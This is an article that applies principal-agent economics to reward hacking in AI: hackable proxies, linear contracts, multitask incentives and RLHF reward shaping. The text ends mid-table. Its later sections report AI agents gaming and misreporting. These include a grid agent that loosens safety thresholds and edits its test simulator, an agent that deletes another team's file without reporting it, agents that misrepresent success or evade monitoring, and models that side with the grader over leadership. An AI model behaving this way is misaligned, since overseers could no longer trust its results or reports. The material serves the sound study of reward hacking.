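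Such a change exists for every reward function that is not proportional to output, up to an added constant. Both averages are linear in the probabilities, so each has one direction in which it rises fastest. Unless these directions coincide, the agent can change the probabilities so that one average rises and the other falls. The general proof replaces the probabilities with visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take each action in each state. Average score is linear in these counts in any environment. The open set plays much the same role as Carroll's richness assumption, since it lets the agent move in any direction.

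More proxies are unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Suppose the agent must choose one button and press it every time. A proxy that rewards only an output of 200 then gives 0, 0 and 200 for outputs of 0, 100 and 200. It ignores the difference between the first two buttons but never reverses the order of any two, so the pair of reward functions is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, on any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts, every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it.

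*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that wording by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, every proxy either ranks them correctly (equivalent), reverses them (hackable) or scores them equally (trivial).

The second theorem offers little protection to a designer who cannot list the agent's options, because one missing policy can be enough to make the pair hackable. Suppose the three-button agent also has a policy that produces 200 with a 30% chance and otherwise nothing. That policy averages 60, but a reward given only for producing 200 ranks it above the button that always produces 100.

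Skalse and colleagues give a more everyday example, a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning it earns more than cleaning the other two rooms together but is worth less, so the proxy is hackable. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot can only choose whether or not to clean each room. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the same proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the bedroom with 90% probability earns only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

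Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict, and this robot also shows why. A proxy counts as hackable if it scores a good policy below a worse one, even if training would never lead from the good policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, but they still conclude that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to find a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before deployment.

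A less demanding definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), fits the idea of a guarantee better. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents it, the proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If we ignore costs and take work as the reference policy in the running example, a reward for any positive output and a reward only at 200 both have a correlation of 0.82 with output while the agent works. Yet average output can fall to 75 under the first and to 50 under the second. Under the proportional reward, it can't fall below 100, whatever else the agent can do.

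Even a perfect reward function can fail if the agent trains in an imperfect simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of the first theorem for two models of how the world responds. On large sets of policies, unless one model is trivial, the two either rank all policies alike or rank some pair in opposite orders. Here, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies is not guaranteed to avoid the problem. Rewarding the agent in exact proportion to simulated output therefore gives no general guarantee about real output.

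### Does the economics of agency cover surprises?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't think of everything, because drafting is expensive or because a court could not verify some of the facts. Designers leave gaps in reward functions because they overlook side effects, because engineering is expensive or because nobody knows how to make a system learn some of the things they want. Contract writers and designers may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it later.

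Courts, customs and shared expectations fill in much of what people leave out of contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is to build AI systems that can draw on the same background. Carroll's approach does not need this background, but only because his principal can measure everything it cares about.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson draws a more reassuring conclusion from the analogy. He was replying to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI systems would pursue easily measured goals until people gradually lost control. Hanson notes that the large literature on agency typically assumes perfectly rational agents and still finds only modest "agency rents", meaning what agents earn beyond the least they would work for. It has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He doubts that a twelve-year-old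 monarch would do better by choosing a less capable person to run the kingdom. He argues that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to explain why.

One reply is that in most of these models the principal knows every action the agent could take, so the models can't show what happens when the principal overlooks one. Adding a harmful action that the principal doesn't know about may not teach us much, because the harm then follows directly from the assumption. We also can't use such a model to estimate how many dangerous options a real designer has missed.

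Carroll's model bears on both positions. It shows that economists can learn something from modeling a principal who is unaware of the agent's options, since neither the linear contract nor the square-root share is obvious from the assumptions. But it also shows that one additional option can make a perfectly rational agent much worse for the principal. Under the bonus of 100, adding the 1% long shot cut the principal's payoff from 75 to 1. Whether a more capable agent is dangerous depends partly on how the principal rewards it, so the monarch would need to choose the contract as carefully as the candidate.

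We can learn little about catastrophes from the model, though, because output in it is never negative. A fixed share never pays out more than output, so at worst the principal gets nothing. Once large losses are possible, limited liability can make a fixed share dangerous. An employee on a half share would accept a gamble that took no effort and had equal chances of gaining 200 and losing a million, because the employee would share the gain but not the loss. A reward function can put a matching penalty on the loss, but only if the measured result includes it. The modest rents that Hanson cites are therefore weak evidence about cases where an agent can do serious damage that nobody has thought to measure.

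### Agents that learn

All the bounds that start from a known policy assume that the agent scores at least as high as that policy would. Stanczak and colleagues similarly assume that reward drives the agent's action. A trained agent need not behave this way. The training algorithm uses reward to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others, whereas money is something a person receives and wants more of. The result of training depends on what the agent happened to try.

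An agent will not learn to prefer an action it never tries. A poorly shaped reward may therefore do no harm for a long time if the agent never tries the long shot. But if it never tries work, no reward function guarantees 100. Even an agent that scored well throughout training may behave differently in a situation that training did not include.

Part of the argument still works as a check on a finished agent. Average output is at least average reward divided by $s$, whatever the agent is trying to do and however it learned. Suppose the designer measures an average reward equal to 90% of what work would earn. Under the proportional reward, average output is exactly 90. It could be as low as 67.5 if the agent is rewarded for any positive output, and as low as 45 if it is rewarded only for an output of 200. The check applies only to the conditions in which the designer measured the reward.

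A learner that relies on past rewards also responds late when they change. Suppose it chooses whichever action would have earned the most in total over all past rounds. The principal pays a half share for 100 rounds, and working earns the agent 2,500 on average after costs. If the principal then stops paying, each further round of work costs the agent 25, so working stays ahead of idling for another 100 rounds. The principal averages 75 per round over the 200 rounds, compared with 50 if it had kept paying. A perfectly informed agent would have stopped working as soon as the pay stopped. Designers of AI systems routinely rely on something similar, since a deployed model usually keeps working after the rewards have stopped.

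Several papers study repeated contracts between parties that learn from experience. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list a 2024 paper by Guruganesh and others among them and note that this work mostly leaves out tasks in which one step affects the next. Their own model covers such tasks and is meant for AI agents with different owners, where nobody can simply rewrite another agent's reward function. Payments in this model cost the principal money, so the principal must again decide how much to pay.

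The method alternates between finding the agent's best policy for the current contracts and improving the contracts in light of that policy. For a task of $T$ steps, it reaches an equilibrium in at most $T+1$ rounds. A deep learning version was also tested in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth five times as much to it as one of the other colour, so both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone. The learned payments came close to an equilibrium. A simpler hand-written scheme with the same budget left the agents significantly worse off.

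In one state of the illustrative example, a lot depends on whether reward is free and whether the list of actions is complete. The agent can choose an action that costs 0.8 and has a 90% chance of a good outcome, or one that costs nothing and has a 10% chance. The good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal.

| Situation | Payment for the good outcome | What the principal can count on |
|---|---|---|
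| Payments cost money, no other actions | 1 | 0.50 |
| Payments cost money, other actions possible | 0 | 0.16 |
| Reward is free, other actions possible | 10 | 1.28 |

If the agent has only the known actions, a payment of 1 is just enough to make it take the costly action. If it may have others, that payment guarantees the principal only 0.06, and a principal who uses the maxmin criterion does better to pay nothing and rely on the costless action. A designer who can give a reward of 10 for free can count on most of the 1.40 that the costly action produces on average.

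An agent may also misunderstand its options. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows how the environment works and an agent who acts on a different model of it. In 20 small simulated tasks with randomly drawn rewards and costs, the principal had to promise this agent higher payments than a well-informed agent would have needed. But the agent overestimated how often it would collect them, so the principal paid less in the end and was better off.

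That outcome depended on the principal knowing both the environment and what the agent believed. Without this knowledge, the agent's mistakes can undo any guarantee based on known actions. If the agent in the running example believes that the 1% long shot succeeds 60% of the time, it expects the long shot to produce 120 on average and work to produce 100. It will then choose the long shot under any proportional reward and produce only 2 on average.

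## When the measured result is not what the designer wants

A fixed share protects the average of whatever the principal measures. This is enough in Carroll's basic model, where the principal measures exactly what it wants. Suppose instead that a firm pays salespeople half of the sales they book, but customers may later return the goods. A salesperson who pushes goods on customers who will return them can book as much as an honest one, while the firm gets nothing. Changing the commission schedule would not help, because any schedule based on bookings would pay both salespeople the same amount.

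### How far can value fall short of the measure?

Let $m$ be the measured result, which is never negative, and let $v$ be its true value to the principal. Part of the guarantee survives if $v$ cannot fall too far below $m$. Suppose that every outcome the agent could bring about satisfies

$$v\ge km-d .$$

For the sales firm, $k=0.8$ and $d=5$ would mean that returns never exceed 20% of bookings and that the other harm a salesperson can do is at most 5. The bound below extends Carroll's argument to this case and is not a published result.

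1. As in Carroll's proof, the agent's average pay is at least its known payoff $U_0$, so the average measured result is at least $U_0/\alpha$.
2. The principal keeps $v-\alpha m$, which is at least $(k-\alpha)m-d$.
3. If $k$ exceeds $\alpha$, the principal can therefore count on at least

$$\frac{k-\alpha}{\alpha}\,U_0-d .$$

If work in the running example books 100 on average, a half share gives the agent a known payoff of 25, and the guarantee is 0.6 × 25 − 5 = 10. The worst case is a costless action that books slightly more than 50 on average but is worth only 35. The agent takes 25 of that, leaving the principal with 10.

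The best share is now $\sqrt{kc/E}$, where $E$ is the average measured result of the known action, and it guarantees $(\sqrt{kE}-\sqrt{c})^2-d$.

| Least value per unit measured, $k$ | Best share | Guarantee before subtracting $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 15.6 |
| 0.6 | 39% | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 32% | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0 |

The principal should offer a lower share when the measure is less reliable, because each measured unit is worth less. With a share above $k$, the principal can lose money. If $k$ is 0.4, a salesperson who is paid half of measured sales could book 200 of sales worth 80 to the principal and collect 100.

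No useful $k$ exists if an unforeseen action can raise the measure while the value stays at zero. If the agent could fake a measured result of 200, the condition would require $d$ to be at least $200k$. The agent's known payoff cannot exceed $200\alpha$, the pay for the highest result, so the first term of the guarantee is at most $200(k-\alpha)$. Subtracting $d$ always leaves a negative number. A principal who faces private benefits can add them to the cost of the known action, but here that would only raise the payment for a faked result.

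A designer who gives reward for free needs only a positive $k$, since it has no share to cover. Average value is then at least

$$k\left(E-\frac{c}{\alpha}\right)-d .$$

With $k=0.8$ and $d=5$, a reward scale of 10 secures 73. A larger scale brings this closer to 75 but never past it, so no amount of reward makes up for the gap between the measured result and what the designer wants.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any imperfect proxy ranks some policies wrongly. The constants $k$ and $d$ limit how bad such a mistake can be. But the designer can't determine them from past data, which cover only actions the agent has already taken. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this problem extremal Goodhart, in which strong optimisation moves the agent outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. A believable $k$ has to come from a constraint that applies to every action,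 such as a cap on returns.

### Paying for one task when there are two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines the harm an incomplete measure can do, using the example of a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to teach what the tests cover, and argued that a fixed wage would be better.

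Let $t_1$ be effort on basic skills, which the tests measure, and $t_2$ effort on thinking skills, which nobody measures. An extra unit of each is worth $B_1$ and $B_2$ to the school. Effort costs the teacher $C(t_1,t_2)$, and subscripts on $C$ stand for second derivatives. If the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate of pay for measured basic skills is

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)},$$

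where $r$ and $\sigma^2$ again stand for risk aversion and noise, which lower the rate as they do with a single task. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the effort that thinking skills lose for each extra unit spent on basic skills. The numerator is therefore the net value of a little more basic-skills teaching, after subtracting what it displaces.

Under a fixed wage, a hypothetical risk-neutral teacher spends 20 hours a week teaching basic skills and 20 teaching thinking skills. Each extra hour on one task raises the marginal cost of that task by $1 and of the other by $0.50. Each dollar the school pays per hour of teaching basic skills therefore adds 1⅓ hours to that task and removes ⅔ of an hour from teaching thinking skills. An hour of teaching basic skills is worth $12 to the school.

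| Value of an hour of thinking skills | Best rate for an hour of basic skills | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| 12 | 6 | 28 | 16 |
| 24 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | −3 | 16 | 22 |

In the third row, the school should pay nothing for test scores even though they measure basic skills perfectly. If it paid the full 12, the teacher would work eight more hours at an additional cost of 96, but the total value of the teaching would stay at 720. The negative rate in the last row is not practical if teachers can lower scores at will, so the school should pay zero there too.

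The best rate depends heavily on the sign of $C_{12}$. If an hour on one task made the other easier by the same amount, the best rate in the third row would be 24 instead of zero.

Holmström and Milgrom also give a case in which a fixed wage is exactly optimal. A home remodelling contractor divides attention between finishing on time and working with care and courtesy. The owner can measure only whether the job is finished on time. The job is worth nothing without some care, and the contractor minds only the total attention spent. If the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor puts all their attention into punctuality. With a fixed wage, the contractor is indifferent about the split and follows the owner's instructions.

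A fixed wage works only if the contractor will do some work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point. The agent in the running example does not, so it would idle on a fixed wage. An AI designer has an equivalent of the fixed wage only if the agent already behaves usefully before the reward has any effect. A language model trained to imitate people may do so.

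The principal can also keep the reward the same and limit the activities that compete with the unmeasured task. It can ban some of them, which Holmström and Milgrom expect to see most where performance is hard to reward. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one agent, with strong incentives, and the others to a second agent on flatter pay. Holmström and Milgrom cite evidence from the electronics industry, where difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force instead of independent representatives. Splitting tasks does not help when both are part of the same act, as when a worker trades quality for speed.

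Even with one task, a reward scheme can lead to the wrong effort if effort changes the measure and the value by different amounts. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the principal's objective generally fails to produce ideal effort, even from a risk-neutral agent. Suppose a support worker handles hard and simple requests equally often. A unit of effort on a hard request is worth 2 to the firm but adds 1 to the worker's score. On a simple request, it is worth 1 and adds 2. Effort $e$ costs $e^2/2$, so the ideal is 2 units on a hard request and 1 on a simple one.

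A worker who earns $\alpha$ per point puts in efforts of $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, so whatever the rate, more effort goes to the task that should get less. The best rate is 0.8, which achieves 64% of the ideal surplus. Above 1.6, the scheme is worse than no incentive. The past correlation between score and value would not reveal this, because it also reflects luck and the mix of requests. The firm needs to know how score and value each respond to the worker's effort.

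### Pushing an incomplete proxy to its limit

In the teacher example, bad incentives waste effort but cannot do unlimited damage. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising an incomplete proxy does unlimited damage. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, but the designer can include only some of them in the proxy. More of any attribute is better, and a physical constraint forces trade-offs between them. The agent loses nothing by changing the world, and it does so step by step until the proxy can go no higher.

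The example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. The table shows one possible path, starting with high diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
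|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy becomes a bad guide after the first half of the path. The first theorem is that if the process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, since otherwise the agent could convert a little more of that attribute into something the proxy counts.

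The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, for any given standard, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that standard. (Formally, the set of feasible states with true value of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$.) Second, some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. The first condition typically holds when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. It fails if gaining one unit of revenue always means losing one unit of well-being and the two are equally valuable, because the agent can then trade one for the other indefinitely without changing the total value.

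The recommender example shows a limited loss. Because the constraint uses squares, pushing diversity far below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nevertheless present the example as meeting the theorem's conditions.

They also apply the maxmin criterion, with the same result as a measure that the agent can fake. The agent might destroy any amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the best guarantee is zero, and the designer gets it by switching the agent off at once. Their remedies therefore restrict what the agent can do:

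- **Limit its impact.** If the agent must leave unmentioned attributes as they are, every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the table, however, the starting point already uses all the resources, so this agent could only shift resources between revenue and quality and would add nothing to the 16.
- **Keep updating the proxy.** The designer mentions the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, lets the agent make a small change, then chooses again. Here that means revenue and quality until all four attributes reach 5, when the designer should stop. The agent must not waste resources, move faster than the designer can react or interfere with the updates.
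- **Combine the two.** The proxy mentions the most and least valuable attributes at each step, and the agent leaves the rest alone. This converges to the best possible state.

Updating helps a designer who can recognise all the attributes but cannot put them all into one objective, though it does not help one who has not noticed that well-being matters.

Stopping early is a cruder remedy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that some limit on optimisation can leave the agent better than an untrained one, even when the reward contains little information about what the designer wants. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but does not give a method for finding them. For example, a designer who saw only the proxy column of the table would have no reason to stop at 10.

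They also argue that specifying a safe reward for an extremely capable agent would take a prohibitive amount of information. Their lower bound is

$$\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\text{safe value}\,\|\,\text{value from an arbitrary goal}\bigr).$$

Here $p$ is the agent's best chance, on average, of bringing about any particular outcome, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two values are when treated as probabilities. If $p$ is one in a million and the values are 0.5 and 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get far larger figures by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify. But their derivation requires only enough information to pick out some safe outcome, which is a small amount unless safe outcomes are extremely rare.

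### Does evaluation fall behind as tools multiply?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang apply the 1991 model of several tasks to AI agents and conclude that reward hacking is inevitable. They start from five axioms:

1. Quality has several dimensions, $N$ in all.
2. The evaluation covers only $K$ of them, with $K<N$.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
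4. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions.
5. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does a constant fraction of all pairs of tools.

The agent gives each dimension a weight that mixes the reward $r_i$ with its true importance $w_i$. The distortion index compares this weight with the true one:

$$D_i=\lambda\frac{r_i}{w_i}+(1-\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the influence of the evaluation and $r_i$ is zero for dimensions it does not cover. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered dimensions, which have the lowest index, never get more effort than they should and generally get less. Designers can often compute $r_i$ directly from a reward model, so they could rank the dimensions before deployment. They would still have to list the dimensions and judge their importance, and the index cannot flag one that nobody thought of.

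The index is also less informative than Wang and Huang suggest. They state that when effort is equally productive in every dimension, a covered dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. Suppose that user satisfaction, accuracy and candour matter equally, that quality is the square root of effort, and that $\lambda$ is one half. Suppose also that the reward is 5 for satisfaction, 1.2 for accuracy and nothing for candour.

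| Dimension | Index | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3 | 86% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 1.1 | 12% | 33% |
| Candour | 0.5 | 2% | 33% |

Accuracy gets about a third of the effort it should, even though its index is above 1, because satisfaction attracts much more effort. A designer should therefore compare the indices with one another rather than with 1.

The fixed budget causes this crowding out. If the agent could add effort at a constant cost, and the reward came on top of its existing concern for quality, it would put as much effort into the uncovered dimensions as before. Doubling the budget in this example doubles the effort on all three dimensions, so a more capable agent does better even on candour. Neglected quality also can't fall below zero, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent can actively reduce an attribute.

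The argument about tools is based on counting dimensions. If a tenth of all pairs of tools interact and the designer can run only one check per tool, the checks cover 69% of the dimensions with 10 tools, 17% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. Coverage shrinks towards zero whenever the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

This requires the interacting fraction to stay constant as tools multiply. Wang and Huang argue that the fraction is positive because tools that never interact would bring no benefit in combination. But the fraction could shrink without reaching zero. If each tool interacts with at most five others, there are at most 3.5 dimensions per tool, and a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can keep up. Counting interactions also weights them all equally, so falling coverage does not by itself prove that the loss is growing.

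A single score for the whole result could cover all the interactions at once if it were the true weighted total of all the dimensions. An agent rewarded with that total would divide its effort ideally, however many dimensions there were. The model excludes this reward because it gives the uncovered dimensions no weight. Wang and Huang object to a single score on the grounds that one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly traces reward hacking to the compression of many values into a simple signal. But a score close to the true total is hard to find because the total is hard to measure, not because it is reported as one number.

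### Telling noise, omission and tampering apart

A measure may differ from what the principal wants because it is noisy, because it leaves something out, or because the agent is altering it. To help distinguish these problems, the principal can change the reward rate and check, at least occasionally, whether true value moves with the measure. The principal can also measure the same quantity again by a method the agent cannot influence.

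| Problem | Does value rise in step with the measure? | Does a second reading agree? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Yes, on average | Yes, on average | Keep the reward proportional and average more readings |
| An omitted dimension | Not reliably | Yes | Measure it, protect it, or weaken the reward |
| Tampering | Less than it should | No | Put the measure out of reach, or make tampering unprofitable |

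Noise added after a risk-neutral agent acts does no harm under a proportional reward, because the condition with $k$ and $d$ needs to hold only for each action's averages. According to *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, the measure can even be biased, as long as the principal knows how its average depends on effort. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, assumes an unbiased signal for every task. If doubling all effort quadruples its cost, the best linear contract pays half of each task's worth, like Hurwicz and Shapiro's equal split, and the same rates suit agents of different ability.

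The principal may have to learn what each task is worth. A simple regression of value on a noisy signal underestimates it. With one task, if the noise varies as much as effort does, the estimate is half the true value. Zuo instead uses changes in the contract, which alter effort but not the noise. If a higher rate raises the average signal by 10 and average value by 30, the task is worth 3 per unit. The same experiment would reveal the omitted task in the school that values thinking skills at 24, because raising the rate would improve test scores while barely changing total value.

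Noise is more dangerous when the agent can search through the errors. The errors in a learned reward function are fixed, so training can find behaviour that the function scores too highly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of any gain in the measure is a gain in the goal. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme successes, the very highest scores are mostly due to error, and among them a higher score goes with a worse result. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the goal. The effect is of the same kind when extreme values of both are rare, but they construct a case with more frequent extreme errors in which optimising too far does harm.

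A designer who knows the error distribution can correct for it. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, the options' true values have a standard deviation of 1, and measurement adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. An option that measures −8 almost certainly has a true value of 2, while one that measures 9 almost certainly has a true value of −1. Ranking options by these estimates removes nearly all the noise.

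Such corrections cannot restore a dimension that the measure leaves out. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is closer to Carroll's approach. It trains the agent for the worst case over a set of correlated proxies, which is equivalent to optimising a single objective with a regularising term. The protection depends on whether the set includes the reward the designer wants.

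Holmström and Milgrom note that the cost of manipulation can be chosen so that the best incentives are the same as with a noisy measure. For example, suppose real effort and manipulation each add to the measure and have equal quadratic costs. The best reward rate is then half what it would be without manipulation, and a certain amount of noise would also halve it. But averaging more readings would reduce only the noise.

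Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. They compare this to reports of real agents changing the tests meant to check their code. If the agent could not edit the test suite, it could not earn reward in this way.

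When tampering is possible but penalized, a free reward can be too large. Suppose each faked unit of output brings the agent a penalty of at least 2. At a reward scale of 2 or less, faking gains the agent nothing, so it must produce enough real output to match the payoff of its known action. The bound from the free-reward case, $E-c/\alpha$, still holds and guarantees an average real output of at least 87.5 at a scale of 2. At a scale of 10, working earns the agent 975, while producing nothing and faking 200 units can earn it 1,600 after penalties. The best scale is therefore the highest one at which tampering gains the agent nothing.

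Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent starts to degrade its evaluation only above some level of capability, and they offer a partial argument but no full proof. Whether there is such a threshold depends on the cost of the first bit of tampering. If costs are quadratic, that cost is close to zero, so the agent tampers a little at any positive reward rate. If each unit of tampering costs at least 2, the agent tampers only above a certain reward rate, so the threshold is in the reward rate rather than in capability. If a more capable agent can tamper at lower cost, that threshold falls, and a reward rate that was safe for one version of an agent may be too high for the next.

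## What trained agents show about the shape of a reward

Carroll's unlisted actions are hypothetical, but trained AI agents regularly find real ones. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to complete an ordinary task in 0.8% of test runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

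The test has 25 scenarios, and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It did very well as measured by free space, but it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

All the models faced the same scenarios, so developers evidently have a lot of influence over the rate. We can't tell from the figures how much of the difference comes from the reward and how much from other parts of training.

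### How common is it outside one test?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. Five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). These figures are lower bounds because the automated monitor can miss cases.

Rates in ordinary use appear to be lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. But Zhang counted only severe cases, and test scenarios may offer more chances to cheat.

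Designers can tell an agent what it must not do, but a list of forbidden actions is as hard to complete as a list of possible ones. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested such instructions on 22 models. The strictest ones cut cheating by about three quarters, but some of the remaining cheating moved to other routes.

Agents also learn unlisted actions from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. One agent in a large group may therefore be enough to spread a bad action that the others might never have tried.

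### Do agents learn to please the grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training can move a model towards working out what earns reward and doing it. Training does not necessarily produce an agent that does this.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

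| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions sided with the grader against the leadership, the late one much more strongly. This tendency also increased during the run on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between evaluations. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

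These versions were unfinished, and safety training might have changed the results. Still, the late version resembles the economist's agent more than the early one does. If this holds for other models, mistakes in a reward function will matter more as training continues.

None of these studies compares rewards of different shapes. Many coding tasks use a threshold, since the work either passes the tests or fails. But an agent that can fake a pass could also fake a high score under a proportional reward.

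### Designers who bend the reward

People who train language models often cap or flatten the reward, even though a designer who can measure the right thing should reward it proportionally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model is then trained to score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour.

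In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of transforming the learned score. They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with each one and had another model judge the trained versions against the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Treatment of the learned score | Shape | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
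| None | Straight line | 0.1% |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | Straight line | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the mean | Flat at both ends | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | Levels off at high scores | 47.6% |
| Rescale to between 0 and 1 | Straight line | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | Steep at first, then levels off | 70.8% |

Without any treatment, the learned score kept rising while the responses got worse and became more than twice as long as the starting model's.

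The sigmoid in the last row turns the learned score $r$ into

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response from the starting model. A response that only matches this reference earns 0.5. Beating it by 2 points earns 0.88 and beating it by 4 earns 0.98, so there is little left to gain from a still higher score. Fu and colleagues recommend this shape because they find that high scores are the ones most open to hacking.

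The fifth row complicates that advice, because rescaling to between 0 and 1 achieves nearly the same win rate as the sigmoid while keeping the reward a straight line at any given moment. The line moves when training finds a new highest or lowest score. Most of the improvement may therefore come from making the reward smaller relative to the penalty for drifting, rather than from bending it. This would also fit with the higher win rates that came from increasing the penalty tenfold and from putting a fixed ceiling on the score.

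Fu and colleagues give a different reason for keeping the reward small. Their main training method uses a "critic", a network that predicts future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Capping the reward with a sigmoid helped less with a method that has no critic. To that extent, the cap helps by stabilizing training rather than by changing the agent's incentives.

The benefit also has limits. One of four base models did not collapse even without shaping. The sigmoid did little to improve the best version reached during training. It mainly prolonged the period of good performance, giving the designer more time to stop training.

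### When a cap stops a fake

Incentives can still justify a cap if the agent can fake the measure. Suppose the agent in the running example can always fake a measured output of 200, and the fake is worth nothing. Work again yields 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and takes negligible effort. Suppose also that the designer subtracts 50 for any unfamiliar behaviour, which includes faking but not work.

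| Reward | Work earns | Faking earns | Gain from faking | Does a penalty of 50 stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
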